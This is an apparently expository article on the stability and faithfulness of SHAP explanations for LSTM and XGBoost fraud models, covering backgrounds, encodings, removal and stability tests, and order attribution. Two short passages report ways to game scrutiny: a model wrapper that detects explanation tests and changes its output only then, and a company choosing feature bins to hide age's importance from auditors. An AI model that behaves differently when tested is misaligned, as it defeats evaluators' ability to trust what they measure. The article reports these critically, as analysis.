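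Attributions may be less stable for models with many columns. Hwang and colleagues also explained a heart-rhythm model with 278 columns, using KernelSHAP's default setting, which keeps only ten features. Two runs shared only about five of those ten, and the top feature differed in more than a third of the comparisons. Fraud models with hundreds of columns could have the same problem, although interventional TreeSHAP would remove the part of the noise that comes from sampling coalitions.

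#### How many rows are enough?

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, varied the background size for another neural network that predicted deaths in hospital. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and explained 13,476 admissions with DeepExplainer. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the SHAP values for age from 153 to 11, roughly the tenfold reduction the formula above predicts.

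Yuan and colleagues' rankings of features over thousands of patients were steadiest at the top and bottom. When they divided each ranking into quarters, the average overlap between two runs with 100 rows was 0.90 in the top quarter, 0.79 in the second, 0.83 in the third and 0.95 in the bottom, where 1 means the same features. Hwang and colleagues found that the top features in Give Me Some Credit were unstable, but they ranked features for one person at a time. A steady bar plot for all payments therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation of a single alert is steady.

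Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background dataset as is practical. Psychoula and colleagues needed 6 seconds to explain a neural network's prediction for one IEEE-CIS payment with 600 background rows, and 34 seconds with 4,000.

### Steady values that answer a different question

K-means clustering can keep SHAP values stable when the background is small. It sorts the training rows into, say, 100 clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre. SHAP's version rounds each coordinate of the centre to a value that occurs in the data, and KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster. The centres, and therefore the SHAP values, change little from run to run.

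Hwang and colleagues compared SHAP values computed with k-means or random-row backgrounds to values computed with all the training rows as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. Across the model types, the straight-line distance from the full-data values was three to eight times larger with k-means than with random rows.

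A k-means cluster centre summarises the rows in its cluster, so it smooths away unusual combinations and may not match any real row. A nonlinear model can score the centre very differently from the rows it replaces. As a result, k-means can give nearly the same wrong estimate on every run, whereas estimates from random rows vary around the full-data answer. In the running example, a single cluster has its centre at 7% large and 4% new, which rounds to an ordinary payment. Every run then gives exactly 2 and 2, so repeating the run would not reveal that the answer for all payments is 1.89 and 1.98.

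#### Similar cases for an LSTM

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) chooses a new background for every anomaly. Its models, which include LSTMs, forecast a building's electricity use from the previous 48 hours, with ten features per hour. The system flags an hour when the forecast is too far from the actual use. For each flagged hour, the method uses the 100 most similar histories in the training data as the background. When measuring similarity, it gives more weight to features that matter across the whole dataset.

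Across five buildings, using similar histories as the background instead of random ones reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average. With KernelSHAP, the reduction ranged from 32% for a shop to 70% for a factory. In one example, an LSTM forecast 1.60 for a house that used 4.75. The month and other calendar features ranked highest when the background was random, but earlier electricity use and the weather ranked highest when it consisted of similar histories.

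These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the researchers measured how much a feature's SHAP values varied across different anomalies, not how much they changed when the same anomaly was explained again. Different anomalies may have different causes, so a good method might need to explain them differently. The method also shrinks SHAP values almost automatically, because the base value tends to be close to the model's output when the background resembles the case. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that a background centred on the case gives non-zero values only for functions that are strongly nonlinear or roughly symmetrical around it. At the extreme, a background made only of copies of the alert would give every input a value of zero in every run, so the values would never vary but would also explain nothing.

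Noorchenarboo and Grolinger did not test whether the new values matched the model's behaviour better, so the lower variation is not a reason to choose similar histories. Similar histories may still be the right comparison for a fraud analyst who wants to know why this customer's week scored higher than other weeks like it.

### Re-encoding a feature

How a feature is encoded can also change its rank. The main example in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) is an XGBoost model's prediction of one person's income from census data. Age ranked first among the SHAP values. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth, even though the model was the same.

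Suppose a fraud model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for every year of a customer's age, and the background customers are 50 on average. For an 80-year-old, age gets a SHAP value of 1.5. If the explanation software replaces every age over 60 with that group's median, say 68, and the background average stays at 50, the value falls to 0.9. A transaction amount with a SHAP value of 1.2 would now rank above age. The missing 0.6 does not move to another feature, because the software has explained the score of a 68-year-old, which is 0.6 lower than the score on the alert.

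A team can catch this by checking that the SHAP values and the base value add up to the original score, not the score of the altered input. Hwang and colleagues used a looser test, checking only whether the total still gave the model's original decision. With age split into two to seven ranges, the decision matched for 89% to 95% of people in the income data. They also showed that a company could search for the range boundaries that best hide the importance of age while still passing this test. An auditor who receives only the processed data would not see how the company chose the boundaries.

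In other experiments, the researchers trained a new model on each version of the data. Age then moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. In these experiments the lower value may be accurate, because a model that receives only an age range can't use the exact age. An explanation should use age in the same form as the model does, whether raw or in ranges. But if the model uses ranges, a low value doesn't show that age would matter little in another model.

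#### Merchant codes

One-hot encoding turns a category into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds for a gambling site, subtracts 1 for a supermarket, and adds nothing for other merchants. In the background data, 5% of payments go to gambling sites, 50% to supermarkets and 45% elsewhere. For a payment to a gambling site, the gambling column gets a SHAP value of 1.9 and the supermarket column gets 0.5, because not being a supermarket also raises the score above average.

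A model that starts 1 lower and adds 3 for gambling, 0 for supermarkets and 1 for other merchants would give every real payment the same score. Its SHAP values are 2.85 for the gambling column, 0 for the supermarket column and −0.45 for the column for other merchants. The longest bar is 50% longer than in the first model, but the merchant total is 2.4 in both. If the amount had a SHAP value of 2, it would rank above every merchant column in the first model, but below the merchant total in both.

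The 2025 study therefore adds up the SHAP values of the one-hot columns to measure a category's total effect. The software still builds impossible payments when it calculates those values, such as one made to a gambling site and a supermarket at once. Hwang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by putting the encoding step inside the function that SHAP explains. KernelSHAP then replaces the original merchant code as a whole, and the function converts it into columns before running the model. For an LSTM, a team can do the same with the merchant code at each event.

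Merging categories can also hide an effect. In one of the 2025 experiments, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in a single category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. A bank that puts rare merchant types into one "other" category could similarly hide the importance of a single risky type among many harmless ones.

#### What zero stands for

Encoding matters most when the background is a row of zeros. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out that a linear model's SHAP values depend on how a category such as gender is coded when the single reference is all zeros, but not when it is the mean, which makes the mean a safer choice.

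In the running example, $N$ is 1 for a new device, so a background of zeros represents a small payment from a familiar device, and the amount and the device get attributions of 2 each. If another engineer had instead encoded the device as $K$, which is 1 for a familiar device, the model would give every payment the same score, but a background of zeros would represent a small payment from a new device. The device would then get 0 because it is new in both the background and the alert, and the amount would get 3.

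Scaling also changes what a zero baseline means for numeric columns. Zero is the column's average if the team standardised it, but its smallest value in the training data if the team rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. In an LSTM's input, all-zero events may also be padding for short histories, so a baseline of zeros may represent a customer with no activity.

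## What tests of LSTM fraud explanations have found

After choosing a background and an encoding, a team still has to check whether the attributions match what the model does. Published fraud studies seldom do this. *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection* (Zafar and Wu, 2026) reviewed 49 peer-reviewed articles and found that over 80% used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. Performance can't measure explanation quality, because replacing every SHAP value with a random number wouldn't change the model's predictions.

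In their April 2026 study of IEEE-CIS payments, Uddin and Aziz cited this gap as a reason to test explanations directly. They concluded that an LSTM's explanations were too unstable for a bank to rely on. Uddin's later revision reached the opposite conclusion about stability. Both versions used removal and stability tests but defined them differently.

### Removal tests

A removal test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and reruns the model. If those inputs matter, the model's output should change a lot. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two such metrics. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction drops without the top-ranked inputs, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when the model gets only those inputs, so lower is better.

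Uddin's revision applies both scores to log-odds. Let $x$ be the payment, $f$ the model's score and $b$ a random row of training data. For the $k$ columns that the explanation ranks highest,

$$C_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\,[\,f(x \text{ with its top } k \text{ columns from } b)\,],$$

$$S_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\,[\,f(x \text{ with all its other columns from } b)\,].$$

Dividing each measure by the whole effect, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)]$, puts different models on one scale. A normalised comprehensiveness of 0.5 means that replacing the top columns removed half of the difference between the payment's score and the average background score.

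Both scores depend on the model as well as on the explanation. We can see this by removing or keeping just one of two features, a large amount or a new device, in the three earlier models where each had a SHAP value of 3.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $-4 + 6\max(A, N)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $-4 + 3A + 3N$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $-4 + 6AN$ | 1 | 1 |

The SHAP values are exact in every row. But they get the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency when the evidence is redundant, and the best comprehensiveness and worst sufficiency when the model needs both pieces of evidence. In a model that only adds up its columns, the two scores always sum to 1, and comprehensiveness is the top columns' share of the effect. A removal test can therefore compare two explanations of the same model, but a difference in scores between two models may come from the models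 rather than the explanations.

A dishonest developer can also inflate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when a tester has removed part of a text and changes the model's output only then. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on complete texts. The trick works because texts with missing parts look different from ordinary ones, and a payment with ten columns from another customer can look just as unusual.

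### Kinds of stability

A stability test changes something that should matter little and measures how much the attributions change. Rerunning the explainer with new random draws measures its sampling error, which the previous section covered. Drawing a different set of payments shows whether a summary of many payments depends on which ones are included. Retraining the model from a new random start, or adding a little noise to the inputs, changes what the model computes as well as the explanation.

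Explanations can vary between training runs and still be faithful. Hwang and colleagues point out that two runs can produce equally accurate models that behave differently, and faithful explanations of them should differ too. Explanations can also be stable but wrong, as the values from k-means backgrounds were.

The usual measure for comparing several rankings is Kendall's W. If $m$ rankings cover $n$ features, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that feature $i$ receives, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

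$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For $m$ unrelated rankings, it averages $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three rankings but only 0.03 for thirty, so W values are hard to compare between studies with different numbers of rankings. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to compare, and it equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$ when there are no ties.

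Explanations may be less stable when the outcome is rare. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) tested SHAP and LIME on four public credit datasets. Models trained to minimise a lender's costs had significantly less stable feature rankings than traditional models, and the gap widened as defaults became rarer. Many fraud teams also account for costs when training models, because missing a large theft costs more than missing a small one.

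### The April results and the reversal

Uddin and Aziz used DeepExplainer for their LSTM. They drew 30 subsamples of 200 test payments each, ranked the columns by importance in each, and got a W of 0.496, compared with 0.991 for XGBoost with TreeExplainer. The LSTM's figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between the rankings from two subsamples. A sample of 200 payments contains only about seven frauds, so some variation is expected, but XGBoost's rankings barely changed with samples of the same size. Uddin and Aziz had set 0.5 as the level below which a bank should be cautious about using the explanations in its model documentation.

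They also compared DeepExplainer's ranking for the LSTM with KernelExplainer's on 200 payments. The correlation was 0.489, which means that columns near the top of one list tend to be higher in the other, with many large exceptions. They incorrectly describe this as agreement on approximately half of the rankings. The correlation also doesn't show which explainer was wrong, because KernelExplainer's estimates for hundreds of columns have a good deal of sampling error.

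Uddin and Aziz's removal test measured AUROC instead of the change in each payment's score, and its results for the LSTM are hard to believe. Removing the top five columns lowered the AUROC by 0.553, but removing the top ten lowered it by only 0.067. With only the top ten columns kept, the result was −0.001, and an AUROC can't be negative. With only the top five kept, the LSTM's result was 0.495, which Uddin and Aziz called near chance. XGBoost's was 0.500, exactly chance, yet they described its explanations as highly faithful. These results suggest a fault in the test, so they are poor evidence against the LSTM's explanations.

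The April study used attributions to build a "SHAP-guided" ensemble. For each payment, the ensemble averaged the LSTM's and XGBoost's scores, with weights that depended on how closely the two models' attributions agreed. Uddin's revision withdraws all earlier results for this ensemble. The code had used test payments to set the weighting scale, choose the top features and supply the SHAP background. It had also given the LSTM single payments instead of histories and scored the ensemble on only 500 test payments. Uddin couldn't trace the published figures for the full test set to any saved output.

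Rebuilding the old design also showed how much measured accuracy depended on how the data were split. XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.854 when payments were split at random and 0.510 when they were split by date. One possible reason is that a random split puts neighbouring payments from the same card in both the training and the test data, though Uddin didn't test this. Anyone who judged explanations by accuracy, as most of the studies in Zafar and Wu's review did, would have thought them much better under the random split.

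### What the revision measured

For the revision, Uddin trained the models on the first 60% of the payments by date, chose their settings on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. He explained the models' predictions for 2,000 test payments, half of them fraudulent, from 734 cards. He used path-dependent TreeSHAP for XGBoost. For the LSTM, he used expected gradients, the method behind GradientExplainer, with 1,000 training payments as the background.

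The table gives the removal results for the ten highest-ranked of 445 columns, as shares of the whole effect.

| | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds: effect removed by replacing the top ten | 56% | 38% |
| Frauds: effect lost when only the top ten stay | 49% | 59% |
| Genuine payments: effect removed by replacing the top ten | 69% | 42% |
| Genuine payments: effect lost when only the top ten stay | 52% | 52% |

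For frauds, replacing ten random columns removed only about 2% of the effect in either model, which is evidence that the attributions identify columns that matter. But a list of ten reasons shows an analyst a little over half of what raised the score for an XGBoost alert, and well under half for an LSTM alert.

The LSTM's explanations could still be as faithful as XGBoost's. The LSTM may spread its evidence over more columns, in which case even a perfect ranking would get a low score at ten columns. For frauds, the two scores add up to 1.05 for XGBoost and 0.97 for the LSTM, both close to the total of 1 that an additive model would give. Testing whether the LSTM's explanations are less faithful would require comparing several explainers on the same LSTM, and the revision uses only one for each model.

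The choice of replacement values probably didn't cause the gap. The GRAIL experiments showed that a method tends to do better when the test replaces inputs the way the method does. This test uses values from random training payments. Expected gradients does the same but path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't, so any such effect should have helped the LSTM.

The stability results were quite different from those in April.

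| What changed | Measure | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, three random starts | W of column rankings | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| Training run, same payment | Correlation of attributions | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Explainer's random draws | Correlation of attributions | no random draws | 0.990 |
| Sample of 500 payments | W of column rankings | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| 1% noise in the inputs | Overlap of top ten | 0.654 | 0.997 |

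The LSTM was more stable than XGBoost in every comparison that covers both. Uddin attributes the reversal to the change of explainer and to the new definition of stability. The definition can't be the whole reason, because W rose from 0.496 to 0.986 even in the test with samples of 500 payments, which is close to the April test. The change of explainer is a plausible cause, because DeepExplainer has trouble with recurrent layers. But the LSTM, its training data and its inputs also changed, so comparing the two studies can't show which change was responsible. Running both explainers on one trained LSTM would be a much better test.

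The three LSTMs in the retraining test learned from the same payments and differed only in their random starting points. Uddin suggests that an analyst would see much the same leading reasons after the bank retrained the model. But a bank retrains because it has new data, which could shift the rankings more than different starting points did.

The noise test added random changes to 139 continuous columns, with a standard deviation equal to 1% of each column's own. The overlap is the number of columns that appear in both top-ten lists, divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 0.654 means that roughly two of XGBoost's ten leading columns changed. If one of XGBoost's trees splits at $500, noise that moves a payment from $499 to $501 sends it down another branch, and both the score and the SHAP values can jump. An explanation that changes with the score correctly reflects the model,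 but an analyst may still find it odd that two nearly identical payments come with different reasons. This is less likely with an LSTM because it responds more smoothly.

#### Stable explanations of a weaker model

The LSTM had the most repeatable explanations but was the worst at finding fraud, so repeatability would have been a poor basis for choosing among these models. It caught 34% of the frauds and 56% of its alerts were false alarms, compared with 44% and 43% for XGBoost.

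Uddin also tested whether agreement between the two models' explanations is useful. He measured agreement for each payment as the rank correlation between the two models' attributions for the five columns that mattered most overall. The rebuilt ensemble relied almost entirely on XGBoost when the explanations agreed, and gave the LSTM a weight of 0.4 when they conflicted. Its PR-AUC was 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for XGBoost alone, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0027 to 0.0074. Using a fixed weight for every payment did about as well, with a PR-AUC of 0.5027. Tests on three other periods found no consistent advantage either.

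Uddin also tested whether agreement between the two models' explanations shows which model to trust, using the 2,880 test payments on which their decisions differed. Agreement identified the LSTM's correct decisions with an AUROC of 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.360 among the frauds, so higher agreement tended to go with XGBoost being right. Agreement was also a little higher for frauds that a model caught than for those it missed, which suggests that it marks payments both models find easy. Uddin ran this analysis after seeing the other results and treats it as exploratory. Even so, an analyst has no good reason to treat two matching explanations as a second opinion, since both models learned from the same payments and columns.

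#### The history stayed fixed

These tests provide very little evidence about the sequential part of the LSTM. Uddin explained only the current payment's columns and held the card's history fixed, so the base value already included anything the earlier payments added to the score. The 38% is therefore a share of the difference between this payment and random payments after the same history. If a suspicious payment the day before had already raised the score, the attributions and the removal test would reflect that only through the 14 columns that summarise earlier payments.

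Uddin states this limit and adds that the analysis doesn't explain what the order of events contributes. The order may not have contributed much. When he repeated the study on three earlier periods, the procedure for choosing the history length set it to zero in two of them, which makes the LSTM an ordinary network that scores one payment at a time.

### What event attributions miss

TimeSHAP varies the history, but even correct attributions for every event may not show whether the order of events matters to the model. Suppose two models start from a score of −4. Model 1 adds 6 if a password change comes *before* a large payment. Model 2 adds 6 if the history contains both, in any order. In the alert being explained, a password change is followed by a large payment, and routine logins replace any event left out of the calculation. Both events then get an attribution of 3 under either model.

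Both models score the full history at 2 and score it at −4 if either or both events are missing. Since the models agree on all four coalitions, any calculation based only on those scores gives the same result for both. The password change and the payment each get a SHAP value of 3. The asymmetric version, which adds events in order of time, doesn't distinguish the models either, because it gives 0 to the password change and 6 to the payment under both.

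The difference between the models matters to an investigator because Model 1 has learned a takeover pattern, while Model 2 would also raise an alert for a customer who bought a television and then changed the password as a precaution. Removal tests can't distinguish the models either, since removing an event lowers the score by 6 in both.

The attributions for the takeover alert that Bento and colleagues describe also don't show whether the model used the order of events. The analysts saw a familiar sequence of a settings change, a login and payments because they read the events from left to right. The attributions are consistent with a model that has learned that sequence, but also with one that reacts to any recent settings change together with payments.

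### Testing order directly

Swapping the events and rerunning the two models shows that they differ. With the payment first, Model 1 scores −4 and Model 2 still scores 2.

After swapping two events in a real history, a team has to recompute columns such as the minutes since the last password change, or the history will be inconsistent. It is better to leave the timestamps in place and exchange only the events' contents, because otherwise the model may receive a history that runs backwards in time. Moving an event also changes its distance from the end of the history, and recurrent networks often respond more to recent events. For the takeover alert, a team could therefore move the settings change to just after the payments and then, as a control, move an unimportant login by the same distance. If the score fell a lot only in the first case, that would be good evidence that the position of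 the settings change matters.

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, turn this idea into an attribution method. They argue that existing methods mix up the effect of an event with the effect of its position, and they note that TimeSHAP doesn't explicitly estimate the importance of order. OrdShap rearranges the events, computes Shapley values for each arrangement, and averages them separately for each position. Let $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ be the average Shapley value of event $i$ over all arrangements that put it in position $\ell$. For a history of $l$ events, the *value importance* of event $i$ is its average over all positions,

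$$\bar\gamma_i = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{\ell=1}^{l}\gamma_{i,\ell}.$$

An event's *position importance* is the slope of the line that best fits $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ against $\ell$. A positive slope means the event raises the score more when it comes later.

| | Model 1 (password change first) | Model 2 (any order) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each event | 3 | 3 |
| Value importance of each event | 1.5 | 3 |
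| Position importance of the password change | −3 | 0 |
| Position importance of the payment | 3 | 0 |

In Model 1, the password change adds 3 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value importance is 1.5 and its slope is −3. The value importances no longer add up to the difference between the alert's score and the base value. In Model 1 they add up to 3, the average effect over both orders.

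OrdShap can also reveal a pattern that SHAP misses. If a history contains the same two events in the harmless order, Model 1 scores −4 whichever of them are present, so both SHAP values are 0. OrdShap still gives the values in the table, which would show a developer that the model's score can depend on these events and that only their order kept it low.

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on transformers that predict death or a long stay in intensive care from a patient's tests and medicines. In one patient's record, KernelSHAP gave a high value to a bedside glucose test, but OrdShap attributed most of that test's effect to its late position in the record. For 200 cases per model, the researchers also moved events earlier or later as the position importances suggested. The model's confidence in its prediction generally rose or held steady, whereas moving events according to other methods'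 attributions had no effect or lowered it. This comparison favors OrdShap because the sign of a SHAP value is not meant to show which way to move an event. None of the experiments involved fraud or an LSTM. The number of possible event orders grows much faster than the number of coalitions, so applying OrdShap to a history of 139 events would require heavy sampling or pruning.

#### Shuffling whole datasets

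Before explaining how the order of events affected single alerts, a team can check whether the model uses order at all by shuffling the events in every test history and measuring how much accuracy falls. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for models of event sequences, did this with a GRU and several other networks, keeping each history's last event in place. In similar tests of transformers on blockchain data, *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) shuffled sequences of transactions, and *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) shuffled the logged events within single transactions. The changes below are relative to each model's performance with the true order, and the performance measures differ between rows.

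| Data | Model | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Bank clients' histories (EBES) | GRU | −0.1% |
| Blockchain transactions | Transformer | −4.3% |
| Events in exchange trades (ETH-TraceBench) | Transformer | +1.1% |
| Events in liquidations (ETH-TraceBench) | Transformer | +0.1% |
| Spoken digits (EBES) | GRU | −46.9% |
| Electricity readings (EBES) | GRU | −69.5% |

Recurrent networks can use order, as the last two rows show, but order mattered little on the financial data. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) found the same for forecasts of future events. On most banking datasets, shuffling the history reduced performance little or not at all. In those datasets, a single event type makes up more than half of all events, so a shuffled history often looks much like the original.

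Shuffling only the test data can exaggerate the role of order, since a model may do badly on shuffled histories only because it wasn't trained on any. *EBES* therefore also trained GRUs from scratch on shuffled histories without timestamps. For the bank clients, removing the timestamps lowered performance by 0.89%, and shuffling as well brought the total drop to 0.96%, so timing mattered a little in that dataset and order hardly at all. Shuffling only the test data shows whether a trained model relies on order, while retraining shows whether order contains useful information that a model couldn't get another way.

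A test can also scramble timing and order separately. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* reports the effect of each on the Matthews correlation, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Permuting only the timestamps lowered it from 0.573 to 0.566, and permuting only the transactions lowered it to 0.551.

Order may matter more in payment fraud. In *FraudTransformer*, a project with the bank HSBC, Aminian, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on tens of millions of transactions and other events. It outperformed versions that lacked either its time encoding or its position encoding. Fraud teams therefore can't assume that order is irrelevant to their model, or that an LSTM uses it.

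The average loss from shuffling can also be small even when the model needs the order of events to catch the most important frauds. If only one fraud in fifty depends on order, shuffling every history would make the model miss at most 2% of the frauds it could catch, but those could include most of the account takeovers. A team that investigates takeovers should run the shuffle separately on confirmed takeovers, and should swap events within an individual alert before saying that the model recognised a sequence in it.
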